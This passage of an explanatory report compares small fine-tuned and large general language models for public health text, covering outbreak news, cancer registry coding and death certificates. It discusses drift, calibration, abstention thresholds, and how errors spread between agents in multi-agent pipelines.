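The paper doesn't give the number of reports held back for testing, but nearly all the location-code scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 699, which suggests 233 test reports. If so, PandemIQ got 392 location-code answers right and GPT-4o got 384, which is close to a tie.

An agency can avoid most of this problem by looking codes up in a dictionary first, as Health Sentinel does with place names. PandemIQ's errors on case numbers are harder to avoid. It got 73.39% of case numbers right, up from 65.45% without domain adaptation, so it was wrong about one time in four on a number that epidemiologists need. Domain adaptation made no real difference to how well it named the disease (93.13% with it and 93.99% without).

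The second test used 4,500 news snippets, each with one or more of eight labels, such as outbreak reporting, preventive measures or financial support. The scores are macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the eight labels.

| Model | Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PandemIQ Llama | Domain adaptation and fine-tuning | 79.80 |
| RoBERTa (earlier published result) | Fine-tuning | 76.00 |
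| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuning | 74.51 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | Tailored prompts | 70.99 |
| GPT-4o | Tailored prompts | 66.68 |

RoBERTa, a BERT-family model many times smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, scored higher than the fine-tuned Llama and came within 4 points of PandemIQ. An agency that only needs to sort snippets could get most of the benefit from a model that runs on a desktop computer, without assembling a corpus of half a million documents.

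### Cancer registry reports in British Columbia

*Small or Large?* (Gondara, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar comparison that staff at the British Columbia Cancer Registry ran on their own pathology reports, which are laboratory descriptions of tissue samples. The three tasks had very different amounts of training data. The small models were RoBERTa, with 125 million parameters, and Gatortron, a similar model with 345 million parameters that its developers had trained on clinical text. The staff also domain-adapted both models on a million of the registry's reports. The general model was Mistral Nemo, with 12 billion parameters, used *zero-shot*, meaning with instructions but no worked examples. The scores are again macro-F1, here from 0 to 1.

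| Task | Labelled reports for training | Mistral, zero-shot | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | Gatortron, fine-tuned | Gatortron, adapted and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the registry record this tumour? | 40,000 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Which of 19 tumour groups? | 16,000 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Which of 6 leukaemia types? | 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

The gap in the first row is very large for a registry. A registry's governing bodies set the rules for what the registry must record, and a model learns those rules better from 40,000 labelled reports than from a paragraph of instructions.

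Gondara and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models consistently beat the zero-shot one, but the third row contains an exception. With only 1,000 labelled reports, RoBERTa scored below Mistral, and so did PathologyBERT, another small model, at 0.60. Gatortron beat Mistral with fine-tuning alone, but RoBERTa also needed domain adaptation on the registry's own reports, which raised its score to 0.71. The same adaptation raised Gatortron's score by 11 points on the task with few labels but did not improve it on the two tasks with plenty. In PandemIQ's results, too, domain adaptation helped most where fine-tuning was lightest.

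The team chose Mistral Nemo because it is itself small enough to run on one ordinary graphics card. The study therefore shows that fine-tuning beat prompting among models the registry could run on a desktop computer, but not how the fine-tuned models would compare with the best general models.

### Small general models in a Swiss hospital

*“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026), a study at Lausanne University Hospital, tested six open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on real French-language records. Most of the results were poor, but the researchers used every model zero-shot, so the study did not test small models purpose-built for the hospital's tasks.

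The models did very well at simple retrieval. One test hid two sentences in long discharge letters, one saying that a dinosaur is called Jackson and the other that Jackson is purple, then asked what colour the dinosaur was. Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 of 99.81%. Three of the models also translated letters into English well enough to satisfy the clinicians who checked the translations.

The six models were much worse at finding personal details such as names, dates and telephone numbers, and the best of them had a macro-F1 of 0.34. A French version of RoBERTa, which the hospital had fine-tuned on 3,010 of its own documents, scored 0.94. As in British Columbia, a much smaller model fine-tuned on local labels easily outperformed the larger ones on a narrow task, and here the gap was wider.

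None of the six models was good enough on the open-ended tasks. Clinicians rated the diagnoses and treatments proposed for ten neurology cases mostly between "dissatisfied" and "neutral", and they also disliked the letters that the models rewrote for patients. Automatic scores for summaries were low too, but this is weaker evidence because the scoring counts word sequences shared with a reference text and so marks down a good paraphrase. The researchers didn't test a large model on the same cases, so they can't tell how much of the failure was due to size. The ten cases show that the models make serious mistakes, but a larger sample would be needed to estimate how often.

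Two of the six models had extra medical training, which seems to have made them worse. One gave the name "John Doe" for every patient. The other invented information in 11 of 20 translations, compared with 2 of 20 for the general model it was based on. The Lausanne team suspects that the medical training damaged more basic skills, such as following instructions. PandemIQ's developers avoided or repaired this kind of problem by fine-tuning for each task afterwards. An agency can't assume that a model described as "medical" is better at medical work.

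### Public health tasks and field-trained models

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) did some of the earliest broad testing on public health text. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Public Health Classification and Extraction Tasks* (Harris, Laurence and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 open models on 16 tasks. In the February 2025 update, Llama 3.3 70B was best on eight of them and roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-4 models on the 11 tasks where the agency tested both. These results are now dated, and the agency used only prompts, so they don't show how fine-tuned models would compare.

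They do show how much the task matters. Every model scored above 80% at recognising stomach illness in restaurant reviews. All of them scored below 60% at sorting contacts of mpox patients by type, which requires applying a detailed protocol to each person's account. (The scores are micro-F1, which pools all the answers instead of averaging over categories.)

UKHSA staff later tested fine-tuning on the restaurant reviews. In *LLMs in Public Health*, a personal blog, Harris writes that the team compared prompted open models with a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, and that the best models scored above 90% on each of three tasks. The labelling rules in *Review GIDE* (2025), the paper on this work, suggest that labelled examples help by showing a model what the agency counts as a case. "I got sick after eating at this restaurant" counts as stomach illness unless the reviewer goes on to describe a cough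 and a runny nose. Another agency might use different rules, and its model would need different examples.

Models fine-tuned for a whole field fall between general models and those built for one task. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A suite of large language models for public health infoveillance*, trained open models on many social media tasks, such as recognising why people refuse vaccines, and tested them on tasks left out of the training. None of the models had been given labelled examples of the test tasks, which makes this a fairer comparison than PandemIQ's. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 57.9% on 19 English tasks, compared with 50.7% for GPT-4o. Its lead was smaller on 20 tasks in other languages, at 61.4% to 59.1%.

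Most of the trained model's lead in English comes from three tasks about COVID-19 testing. On one of these, recognising tweets by individual users, it scored 84.3% and GPT-4o scored 25.8%. Without the three tasks, the trained model averages 55.3% and GPT-4o 53.0%. The trained model's 7-billion-parameter version scored slightly lower in English than a general model of the same size (48.7% against 50.7%), but much higher in the other languages.

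A small model can be less accurate than a general one when it is used for a purpose it wasn't built for. *A Bayesian latent class analysis approach for assessing the accuracy*, a study of Canadian interest in tweets about public health measures, found that an off-the-shelf large model identified topics and opinions more accurately than a model built for a different application.

### General models of 2026

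No published test appears to compare PandemIQ with a general model from 2026 on either of its two tasks. GPT-4o's scores can't substitute for that comparison, because newer models may well have passed 86% on the outbreak questions.

In the nearest health comparison, *Anxiety Detection on Social Media* (Huynh and Pham, 2026), models had to recognise Reddit posts from a forum about anxiety. Claude Sonnet 5, a general model from Anthropic, had the highest F1, at 0.846, with no training for the task. A fine-tuned encoder (a BERT-type model) with 110 million parameters had 0.831. The 0.015 difference is small enough that many agencies would prefer the smaller model for its privacy and cost.

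Huynh and Pham then found a weakness that the F1 scores did not show. The word "anxiety" or a variant appears in 69.3% of the anxiety posts, so a model can score well by spotting the word. After they deleted the names of conditions, a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters lost 25.4 points, while the general model they tested this way lost 8.6. A similar weakness would be dangerous in outbreak screening. A classifier fine-tuned on articles containing "dengue" and "cholera" may do well on test articles with the same words, then miss one about an unexplained fever. An agency can check for this before it buys or builds a classifier by deleting the disease names from its own test articles.

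Other comparisons with recent models favour fine-tuning, though they come from neighbouring fields:

- *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) tested models on relation extraction, the task of working out how two things named in a text are connected. The best fine-tuned model, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 0.844 over seven datasets of general text. GPT-5.4 scored 0.693 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.662, both zero-shot. The fine-tuned model had two worked examples in its prompt, but a version without any still reached 0.821.
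- *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (2026) found that fine-tuned small models could match or beat Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at assigning the exact urgency level to emergency patients.
- *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuned models beat every zero-shot model tested at sorting replies to misinformation on Reddit. The best had a macro-F1 of only 0.62, so winning the comparison didn't make it reliable.

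There is less evidence on outbreak text itself. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) tested whether models could identify news articles about the mpox epidemic, a task similar to Health Sentinel's relevance filtering. Fine-tuned encoders did best, but Claude, used zero-shot, was only slightly behind, and the researchers suggest zero-shot models for teams that can't label a training set. About 64% of the articles were relevant, so the test was much easier than screening a live stream in which 13% are.

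*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, to extract outbreaks from research papers. The model identified countries perfectly but was less accurate on finer locations, where PandemIQ and GPT-4o were also less accurate. It found every Lassa fever outbreak, with a precision of 0.83, but for Zika its recall was 0.45 and its precision 0.49. An agency that tested it only on Lassa papers would badly overestimate its accuracy on Zika. The study included no small fine-tuned model, so it can't show which kind is more accurate.

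### When a small model is the better choice

Williams (2026), in *FIT-SLM-HC*, proposes a way of deciding which tasks suit small models. It's a preprint that nobody has peer reviewed, and Williams has not yet tested it in practice. The method rates each task on how much reasoning it needs, how limited the necessary knowledge is, and how fixed the form of the output is. It then compares the small model with a named reference model:

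accuracy ratio = small model's score / reference model's score

Of 18 simpler tasks from published studies, 16 had a ratio of at least 0.90, but in most of these studies only the small model had been trained on the task. The ratio also depends heavily on the reference model and its prompt. Predicting fatigue from wearable sensors had a ratio of 1.53 against one reference model and 0.87 against another. PandemIQ's ratio on the outbreak questions is 1.09 against GPT-4o with tailored prompts and 1.33 against the same model with the original prompts. An agency using this method should write the best prompt it can for the reference model and include some worked examples.

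Of the three ratings, only reasoning showed a steady pattern, with small models falling further behind as tasks needed more of it. This fits the Lausanne results. On present evidence, it is reasonable to use small models to filter news, code tumours and find personal details, but not to write situation reports or advise on closing schools.

The next factor is labelled data, and the amount needed varies. About 3,000 documents were plenty for finding personal details in Lausanne, while 1,000 were too few for two of the small models in British Columbia. The labels should come from the agency's own records if possible. *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (2026) describes a classifier, trained on Kentucky's own pathology reports, that wrongly rejected 0.3% of relevant reports and wrongly accepted 9.7% of the others. Registries can produce such labels cheaply because their staff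 have coded reports by hand for years. A team facing a new disease has no labelled reports, so a prompted general model may be its only option in the first weeks.

Privacy is a reason to run a model locally, but a local model need not be small. A model stored at the usual precision needs about 2 gigabytes of memory for every billion parameters, so PandemIQ needs about 16 and Llama 3.3 70B about 140. The Lausanne hospital had 72 gigabytes across three graphics cards. An agency with better hardware can run a large general model without sending any records outside. Differences in hardware are also why definitions of "small" vary so much. Garg, Raza and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare*, set the limit at 7 billion parameters because that is about the most an ordinary computer can handle, and note that others go as high as 20 billion. Privacy hardly matters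 for public news articles, so an agency processing them can choose a model on accuracy and cost.

Whether a small model saves money depends mostly on volume. Building one has a fixed cost, mainly for labelling, which is recovered through a small saving on each item processed. Suppose a model costs $20,000 to build and saves $0.002 an article. It pays for itself after 10 million articles, which would take 27 days at the 375,000 articles a day that Health Sentinel takes in. A registry with 100,000 reports a year would take 100 years to break even at the same saving per report. Such a registry might still choose a small model for accuracy or privacy, but it would be unlikely to save money. These figures leave out retraining, which adds to the cost whenever the incoming text changes.

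An agency can also use a small model and a general one together. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), a small fine-tuned model sorted survey answers by topic and passed an answer to GPT-3.5 only when its confidence was below 0.5. The combination had an F1 of 97.5% at 4.4% of the cost of using GPT-3.5 for every answer. GPT-3.5 is very old and survey answers are easier to sort than outbreak news, so an agency shouldn't expect the same figures. The arrangement works only if the small model's confidence is low when it is wrong. If it labels an article about an unknown fever as irrelevant with high confidence, the larger model never receives the article.

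## How small models fail in service, and when they should abstain

*Abstention* means that a model declines to answer and passes the item to a person. It is the main safeguard in US cancer registries and in CDC's death statistics. It relies on low confidence to pick out errors, as does the pairing of a small model with GPT-3.5 for survey answers. A benchmark accuracy score doesn't measure how well low confidence picks out errors. It also doesn't show how the model will perform on next year's data, on a disease missing from its training text, or after someone updates the software around it.

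### Drift

*Drift* is a loss of accuracy that happens because the incoming data have changed since developers built the model. The best-known case in public health is Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008 to estimate flu levels from people's searches. Its engineers compared 50 million search terms with CDC's past counts of doctor visits for flu-like illness and kept the terms that matched best. The estimates came out a week or two before CDC's and at first matched them closely.

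In 2009, Google Flu Trends largely missed the first wave of the H1N1 pandemic, which came outside the usual flu season, and Google revised the model. By February 2013, it was estimating more than twice the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that CDC reported. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found in *The Parable of Google Flu* that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks since August 2011. Three-week-old CDC figures gave a better estimate of current flu levels. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

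Lazer and colleagues blame the overestimates on overfitting and on Google's changes to its own search engine. With 50 million search terms and only 1,152 data points to match, some terms were bound to fit by chance. For example, the engineers had to remove terms about high school basketball, which is also popular in winter. Google began to suggest related searches in 2011, and in 2012 it began to return possible diagnoses for searches such as "fever" and "cough". These changes probably led more people without flu to search for it. Lazer and colleagues accept that alarming news coverage, the usual explanation, may also have made healthy people search for flu, but they point out that a single winter's coverage can't explain two years of overestimates.

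No test on data from before 2008 could have caught the second problem, but CDC kept counting doctor visits, so outsiders could see the error. An agency that stops counting by hand once it has a model loses that check.

Data can also differ from a model's training data when an agency borrows the model from elsewhere. In November 2023 the Kentucky Cancer Registry began using a classifier trained on reports from Seattle to filter pathology reports for tumours it must record. In presentation slides from about early 2024, Hanson and Hsu, who help lead the national project behind the classifier, describe a test for drift. They trained the model on reports from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on reports from 2021 and 2022. It got 99.65% right, compared with 99.78% when the training and test reports came from the same years, and they concluded that there was "no evidence of temporal drift".

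That test was sound for Seattle, but the filter did much worse in Kentucky. On 418,166 Kentucky reports, according to *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification*, it wrongly accepted 18.3% of those with nothing to record, about twice the rate of the locally trained model. It produced roughly 48,000 needless reviews and missed about 1,500 relevant reports, compared with 25,000 and 478 for the local model.

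The Seattle filter's true number of misses may be higher. About half of the test reports were ones the filter had rejected, and the researchers counted these as having nothing to record although nobody had read them. Any cancer the filter missed there would count as a correct rejection. Reviewers read 243 of the rejected reports and found no cancers, but a sample of that size can't rule out cancers in about 1.2% of rejected reports, which would be about 2,500 of some 209,000.

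### A disease outside the training text

PandemIQ Llama's domain-adaptation text covers 16 pathogens and stops in April 2024. Suppose a new respiratory virus appears next winter, and a hospital reports that six nurses have pneumonia and have tested negative for influenza and COVID-19. The model can probably extract the location and the number of patients, because the report states them. It is more likely to fail on questions that require knowledge of the disease, such as what it is or whether it spreads between people. The closest match in its training text may be bird flu or an older coronavirus, and an answer based on either would read as fluently as a correct one.

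A classifier has a more basic problem, which comes from the way it calculates confidence. It gives each category a score z and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of category i = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a classifier is trained to recognize three diseases and gives a report scores of 4 for influenza, 1 for COVID-19 and 0 for measles. It assigns influenza a probability of 94%. If another report fits all three diseases much worse, with scores of 1, −2 and −3, the probability of influenza is still 94%. The probability measures how much better influenza fits than the other two diseases, so it can be high even when none of them fits.

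An extra category for "other" helps only if the model learns when to use it, and developers can't supply examples of a disease that doesn't exist yet. But they can simulate one by removing every mpox report from the training data, training the model, and then testing it on those reports. If its confidence stays high, the agency shouldn't rely on confidence to catch the next new disease. A simple rule would be safer, such as having people review every report that contains "unexplained" or "unknown cause", or that lists several negative tests.

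### Wrong and confident

Models make some errors with high confidence because their training labels contained the same errors. In Kentucky, a single specialist sorts incoming reports quickly and keeps anything that might matter. When other reviewers carefully reread 300 reports labeled "reportable", they decided that 62 had nothing to record. The Kentucky model had accepted 61 of those 62. It had learned from its labels to keep doubtful reports, as the specialist does, so there is no reason to expect low confidence when it keeps them.

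Those mistakes took up some reading time. Missed cancers matter more, and the model mainly misses rare ones. It missed 0.01% of reports linked to breast cancer and 0.05% of those linked to lung cancer, while the highest rates were for rare sites such as the tongue, mouth and gum. The researchers also read 30 reports that the model had apparently missed. They found nothing to record in 26 of them, so those labels were probably wrong. The other four were real misses, all of rare conditions. A registry that looked only at the overall miss rate of 0.3% would not see that some cancers are far more likely to go uncounted than others.

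### Keeping many models running

An agency that replaces one general model with many small ones has to maintain separate labels, thresholds and tests for each. If Health Sentinel's team checked each of its 13 relevance classifiers every three months on 500 freshly labelled articles, it would need 26,000 labels a year, about three quarters of the number it used to build the classifiers. People who read Tamil, Assamese and the other languages would have to supply them.

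A model's results can change even if nobody changes the model. When the Kentucky researchers reran the unchanged Seattle filter on reports it had previously rejected, it accepted 1.8% of them. Routine software updates and changes in the data that laboratories send had altered the text that the registry's software extracted from the same stored messages. The researchers noticed because they reran the reports for a paper. A registry could check for such changes every week by keeping a few thousand old reports in their original form, running them through the whole pipeline, and investigating any answer that changes. This would catch software faults quickly, but it can't detect drift because the reports never change.

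### Calibration, coverage and selective risk

*Calibration* is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is 90% confident about each of a thousand records and gets 900 right, it is well calibrated at that level. To measure *calibration error*, developers sort the records into bands by confidence and average the gaps, giving larger bands more weight:

calibration error = Σ (records in band / all records) × |accuracy in band − average confidence in band|

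Here is an invented model that has coded 10,000 records and got 90% of them right:

| Model's confidence | Records | Average confidence | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 5,000 | 98% | 99% | 50 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 3,000 | 90% | 92% | 240 |
| Below 0.80 | 2,000 | 60% | 64.5% | 710 |

Its calibration error is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 4.5, or 2 percentage points, which is good. The agency must now choose a threshold below which the model abstains. Each threshold has a *coverage*, the share of items the model handles, and a *selective risk*, the error rate among those items. The last column assumes a person takes five minutes to code a record.

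| Threshold | Coverage | Errors left | Selective risk | Records for staff | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 | 10.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 290 | 3.6% | 2,000 | 167 hours |
| 0.95 | 50% | 50 | 1.0% | 5,000 | 417 hours |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 adds 250 hours of staff time and removes 240 errors, or about an hour per error, if staff code every extra record correctly. That may be worthwhile for a registry that supplies data for research on rare tumours. An agency that only needs monthly totals might prefer the lower threshold, as long as the errors don't all skew the totals in the same direction.

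### Cancer registries and the 97% requirement

The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) and Oak Ridge National Laboratory have deployed this method on a large scale. NCI funds a network of cancer registries called SEER, which covers about 48% of the US population. Each pathology report needs five codes: the organ, the part of the organ, the tissue type (histology), the side of the body, and the tumour's behaviour, such as whether it is malignant. NCI requires accuracy above 97% before a registry can use a model's codes.

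*Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained and tested on 1.04 million hand-coded reports. Each of the model's five tasks has an extra category, "abstain", which is not used to label any training report. A change to the training formula lets the model assign that category to confusing reports, and the developers tune the model until the codes it gives are accurate enough. After tuning, the codes it gave were between 97.45% and 97.87% accurate.

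| Code | Accuracy without abstention | Share abstained at the 97% target |
|---|---|---|
| Organ | 91.8% | 17.5% |
| Part of the organ | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Tissue type | 78.6% | 78.5% |
| Side of the body | 91.7% | 21.5% |
| Behaviour | 98.0% | 0.3% |
| All five | 52.2% | 87.3% |

The last row matters most for staff, because someone must still handle a report's fifth code even when the other four are good. Only about one report in eight had good codes throughout.

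The 97% is also an average, and results for unusual tumours were very poor. For breast cancers with mixed ductal and lobular tissue, the model abstained on 94.1% of reports and miscoded the other 5.9%. For breast cancers outside the four most common tissue types, it abstained on 97.6% and got 0.1% right, so nearly all the codes it gave were wrong. Some of these apparent errors may be faults in the labels, since registrars often draw on several documents. One report labelled as mixed described only ductal cancer, which is what the model answered. But if a registry published only the automatic codes, its statistics would include no mixed tumours and would count some of them as ductal.

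Live registries have automated a somewhat higher share of coding with a different model. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *autocoding cancer* (2023) describes 13 registries using the laboratory's model, which coded 17.5% of reports automatically at a confidence threshold of 97%. Registrars recheck a subset of these. They review every report below the threshold in full, with the model's suggestion in front of them. Hanson and Hsu later put the automatically coded share at 23 to 27% across 19 registries, with accuracy above 98% on all five codes. They set a goal of coding 50% of reports automatically by the end of 2024.

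The time saved is less certain. Oak Ridge put it at 46,000 person-hours a year, while Hanson and Hsu give about 14,000 for a larger number of registries. A registry considering the system should measure the time saved itself.

Other tasks need far less abstention. Hanson and Hsu report that abstaining on 9% of reports raised accuracy from 90% to 94% for a model that judges whether a cancer has spread. That 9% therefore contained nearly half of the errors, as it should if the confidence score is useful.

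### Coding causes of death

CDC's National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) codes about 3 million death certificates a year. A doctor writes the causes in words, and NCHS converts them to codes from the International Classification of Diseases, tenth revision (ICD-10). Since June 6, 2022, it has used a system called MedCoder for this. CDC's *MedCoder* describes a pipeline that is only partly machine learning. A dictionary and language software first deal with misspellings and variant terms. A model trained on several years of coded deaths then assigns codes, mainly for common causes. Written rules, some inherited from the previous system, pick out the underlying cause, which is the one national statistics report.

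MedCoder also uses a different rule for abstaining. According to HHS's *MedCoder*, an entry in the health department's inventory of AI systems, it rejects causes of death that are complex or often miscoded, and staff code or review these by hand. This rule doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so it still works when the model is confidently wrong about one of these causes, but it can't cover mistakes that nobody has noticed yet. The first deaths from a new disease should go to staff if the certificate gives the disease an unfamiliar name, but MedCoder can't distinguish them from other pneumonia deaths if the certificate lists only "pneumonia".

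HHS says MedCoder codes over 85% of death certificates automatically, up from 70 to 75% under the old system. CDC's *A Timelier Understanding of Death* gives a figure of nearly 90%. On 3 million deaths, that leaves about 300,000 to 450,000 certificates for people to code, down from 750,000 to 900,000. HHS calls the automatic codes accurate but gives no error rate, and no target like NCI's 97%, so MedCoder's coverage can't be compared with that of NCI's system. MedCoder may handle a larger share of records because cause-of-death statements are short, or because more errors are accepted.

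CDC lists regression testing among MedCoder's methods, in which staff rerun known cases after each change to the software. The next big change will be ICD-11, the eleventh revision of the disease codes. Anderson (2023), in *Implementation of ICD 11 for Mortality Reporting in the US*, lists converting MedCoder "if possible", with a new dictionary or another method as the fallback. Deaths coded under ICD-10 can't simply serve as training data for categories that ICD-10 didn't have. The plan includes a study comparing the two revisions, which NCHS needs because it could otherwise mistake a change in coding for a rise in deaths from some cause.

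### Agents that answer five times

An agent's confidence is harder to measure because it takes many steps before it answers, and an early mistake can affect all the later ones. Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, tested several ways of estimating uncertainty at the time of decision. Their agent plays a doctor. It questions a second model that plays the patient, requests laboratory results and scans, and gives a diagnosis. The system runs on the institution's own computers, but its models are large and need data-centre chips. The main test used 551 cases built from past hospital records, covering seven conditions such as appendicitis and pneumonia. The best local model got 90.0% right, compared with 90.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, run through the cloud.

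One measure of confidence uses the probabilities that the model gives to the k tokens of its answer:

probability score = exp( (1/k) × Σ log P(tokenᵢ) )

One main measure is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which takes little extra computation because the model calculates those probabilities anyway. For the other, consistency, the agent works through the whole case five times and software scores how similar in meaning the five diagnoses are, without using the token probabilities.

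Consistency was clearly better than the probability score at separating correct diagnoses from wrong ones. A randomly chosen correct diagnosis had a higher consistency score than a randomly chosen wrong one 86% of the time, compared with 75% for the probability score. With a consistency threshold of 0.90, the agent kept 272 cases (49.4%) and made three errors, for an accuracy of 98.9%. Of the 279 cases it passed to a doctor, it had diagnosed 49 wrongly and 230 correctly. The strictest probability threshold reported kept only 22.5% of cases, at 97.6% accuracy.

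Five runs take about five times as much computing as one. At the same threshold, three runs produced seven errors, five produced three, and ten produced one. The threshold is specific to the set-up. When the researchers changed the software that compares the diagnoses, the share of cases above 0.85 rose from 62.6% to 73.9%, with no gain in accuracy. An agency therefore can't copy the paper's threshold of 0.90 and expect 98.9%.

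Comparing repeated runs can't reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time. Zhang and colleagues found cases in which the agent gave the same familiar diagnosis in every run and overlooked the evidence against it. In one, it diagnosed bone marrow cancer in a patient whose high calcium came from an overactive gland. The same limit probably applies to record coding. *Digital Registrar* (2026) describes a locally run model that extracts registry data from pathology reports. The model's answers hardly varied between runs, yet its accuracy was 92.0%, so comparing runs could have flagged few of its errors.

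### Does confidence fall when accuracy does?

Zhang and colleagues stress-tested an agent by removing the medical history from the model that played the patient, so it made up symptoms, while the laboratory results and scans stayed genuine. The agent's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. Its consistency also fell sharply, as it should. But the probability score barely moved, and for pneumonia it rose while accuracy dropped, so an agency that relied on the score would have had little warning.

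Consistency still separated right from wrong diagnoses as well as before, but the selective risk can still rise because there are more errors to let through. Before the stress test, about 6% of the wrong diagnoses and 54% of the correct ones passed the 0.90 threshold. If those proportions had stayed the same, the extra errors in the stress test would have raised the selective risk from 1.1% to about 4.3%. The fall in consistency should have prevented part of that rise by sending more cases to doctors. The probability score hardly fell, and the same calculation for its strictest threshold gives a rise in risk from 2.4% to about 9%.

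Even consistency worked less well on harder cases. On 990 cases from published case reports, with a different model, no threshold achieved more than 89.9% accuracy, and at that level the agent handled only 32% of cases. About one in ten of the diagnoses it kept was wrong, compared with one in ninety in the main test. These tests were all simulations with clinical cases, and no health agency has tried the method on outbreak reports or registry records.

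*Development and validation of natural-language processing models for automated melanoma service-level monitoring* (2026) reports a more encouraging result under real drift. The developers built their system on one Spanish hospital's skin cancer reports from 1996 to 2019 and tested it on another hospital's from 2025. The last step extracts the thickness of the tumour. At the new hospital it returned a value for 78.9% of reports, a smaller share than before, but every value was right to within 0.1 mm. Abstention worked here, probably because a report either states the thickness or doesn't. However, an earlier step, which decides whether a report describes a melanoma at all, missed about one in eleven melanoma reports, so those never reached the thickness step.

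So abstention can still work under drift when the model needs a specific piece of text and can't find it. It is much less dependable when the new data look enough like the old for the model to answer confidently. Consider again the 10,000 records with the threshold at 0.95. If drift raised the errors among the 5,000 automatic codes from 50 to 400 without changing the model's confidence, the selective risk would be 8%, but staff would still receive 5,000 records and see no sign in their daily work that anything had changed.

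The agency can detect drift by having people code a random sample of the records the model accepted, without seeing its answers. If the error rate rose from 1% to 8%, a sample of 200 should contain about 16 errors instead of 2, which is hard to miss. A rise from 1% to 2% would mean about 4 errors instead of 2, which could easily be chance, so detecting slow drift takes larger samples or several months of results. A new disease may spread too fast for that. In its first weeks, it would be safer to send every record that could involve the disease to a person, whatever the model's confidence.

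## How errors pass between agents

When a model gives an analyst a wrong answer, the analyst may notice and correct it. In a multi-agent system, the answer often goes to another agent first, and that agent may build a risk rating or a draft alert on it. The analyst then sees only the finished document, several steps after the original mistake.

Some researchers expect dividing work among agents to reduce errors. Pinto-Coelho, Teixeira and Carmo (2026), in *The Convergence of Precision and Cognition in Biomedical AI*, back a design in which one agent searches the literature, another summarises it, a third reasons about it and a fourth judges the result. Checkpoints between the agents are meant to stop errors from spreading, and each agent passes on a confidence score so that the judge can weigh its work. The only supporting figure they give is that retrieving documents before answering cut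 invented statements from 8% to 0% in some tasks. A single agent can also retrieve documents, so this isn't evidence that dividing the work helps.

### What each arrangement passes on

A *chain* is a pipeline of agents. The last agent sees only what the previous one wrote, unless the designers also send it the original material.

In an *orchestrator with specialists*, by contrast, the specialists don't see one another's results. The orchestrator can notice when two results conflict, but it usually receives only summaries. If only one specialist read the newspaper, the orchestrator has nothing to compare that specialist's summary with.

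In a *vote*, several agents answer the same question and a program passes on the most common answer. A 2–1 result and a 3–0 result look the same unless the program records the split. In a *debate*, the agents read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds.

A *checker* accepts or rejects another agent's output and can be added to any of these arrangements. A checker that receives only a draft alert can find contradictions within the draft, but it needs the source to find a false statement that is consistent with the rest.

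*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a drawback of using more than one agent. A single agent keeps everything it has read and done in one running history, but agents in a team have to compress that history into messages and can lose information each time they do.

### One wrong count, from a news story to a draft alert

Take again the invented newspaper story about eleven pupils with a rash and one mother's report of a measles diagnosis. Four agents handle it.

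| Agent | What it passes on | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| News | Measles, 11 new cases, at this school | The story reports one diagnosis, at second hand |
| Records | No measles in this district last month | Two samples are still at the laboratory |
| Risk | High risk: 11 cases in a district that had none | The 11 comes from one newspaper |
| Writing | "Officials have identified 11 measles cases, and the risk of further spread is high" | Nobody has confirmed any of the cases |

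The first agent makes the only outright mistake when it records eleven children with a rash as eleven measles cases. Its output format makes the mistake hard to spot. Health Sentinel's event records, for example, have five fields, but none for who made the diagnosis or whether a laboratory confirmed it. Health Sentinel's experts can check a record against other information, but here the next agent has only the record.

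The risk agent then reasons correctly from a false number, and the writing agent turns the resulting risk rating into a sentence more certain than anything in the newspaper. All the evidence of measles comes from one mother's remark, but an official reading the draft might think it has three pieces of evidence behind it: an event record, a database search and a risk assessment. A checker that compared the draft with the event record would approve it, because both give the number as eleven.

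*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent research, sorts *handoff* faults like these into four types: data gap, signal corruption, referential drift and capability gap. The missing source is a data gap, and "measles" in place of "rash" is signal corruption. Referential drift would occur if "cases" meant sick children to one agent and confirmed patients to the next. A capability gap would occur if the orchestrator asked the news agent to judge a laboratory result.

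A system can also produce errors when every agent reports correctly. Suppose the news agent reports eleven sick pupils, and the records agent reports eleven suspected cases notified by local doctors. Both reports are correct and describe the same children, but the orchestrator adds the two counts and passes on 22. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checking each component can't replace checking the whole system, because accidents can come from interactions between parts that all work as designed. It also warns of feedback loops. If the health department published the alert and other newspapers reported it, the news agent could collect those reports the next day as confirmation.

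### Chains and checkers

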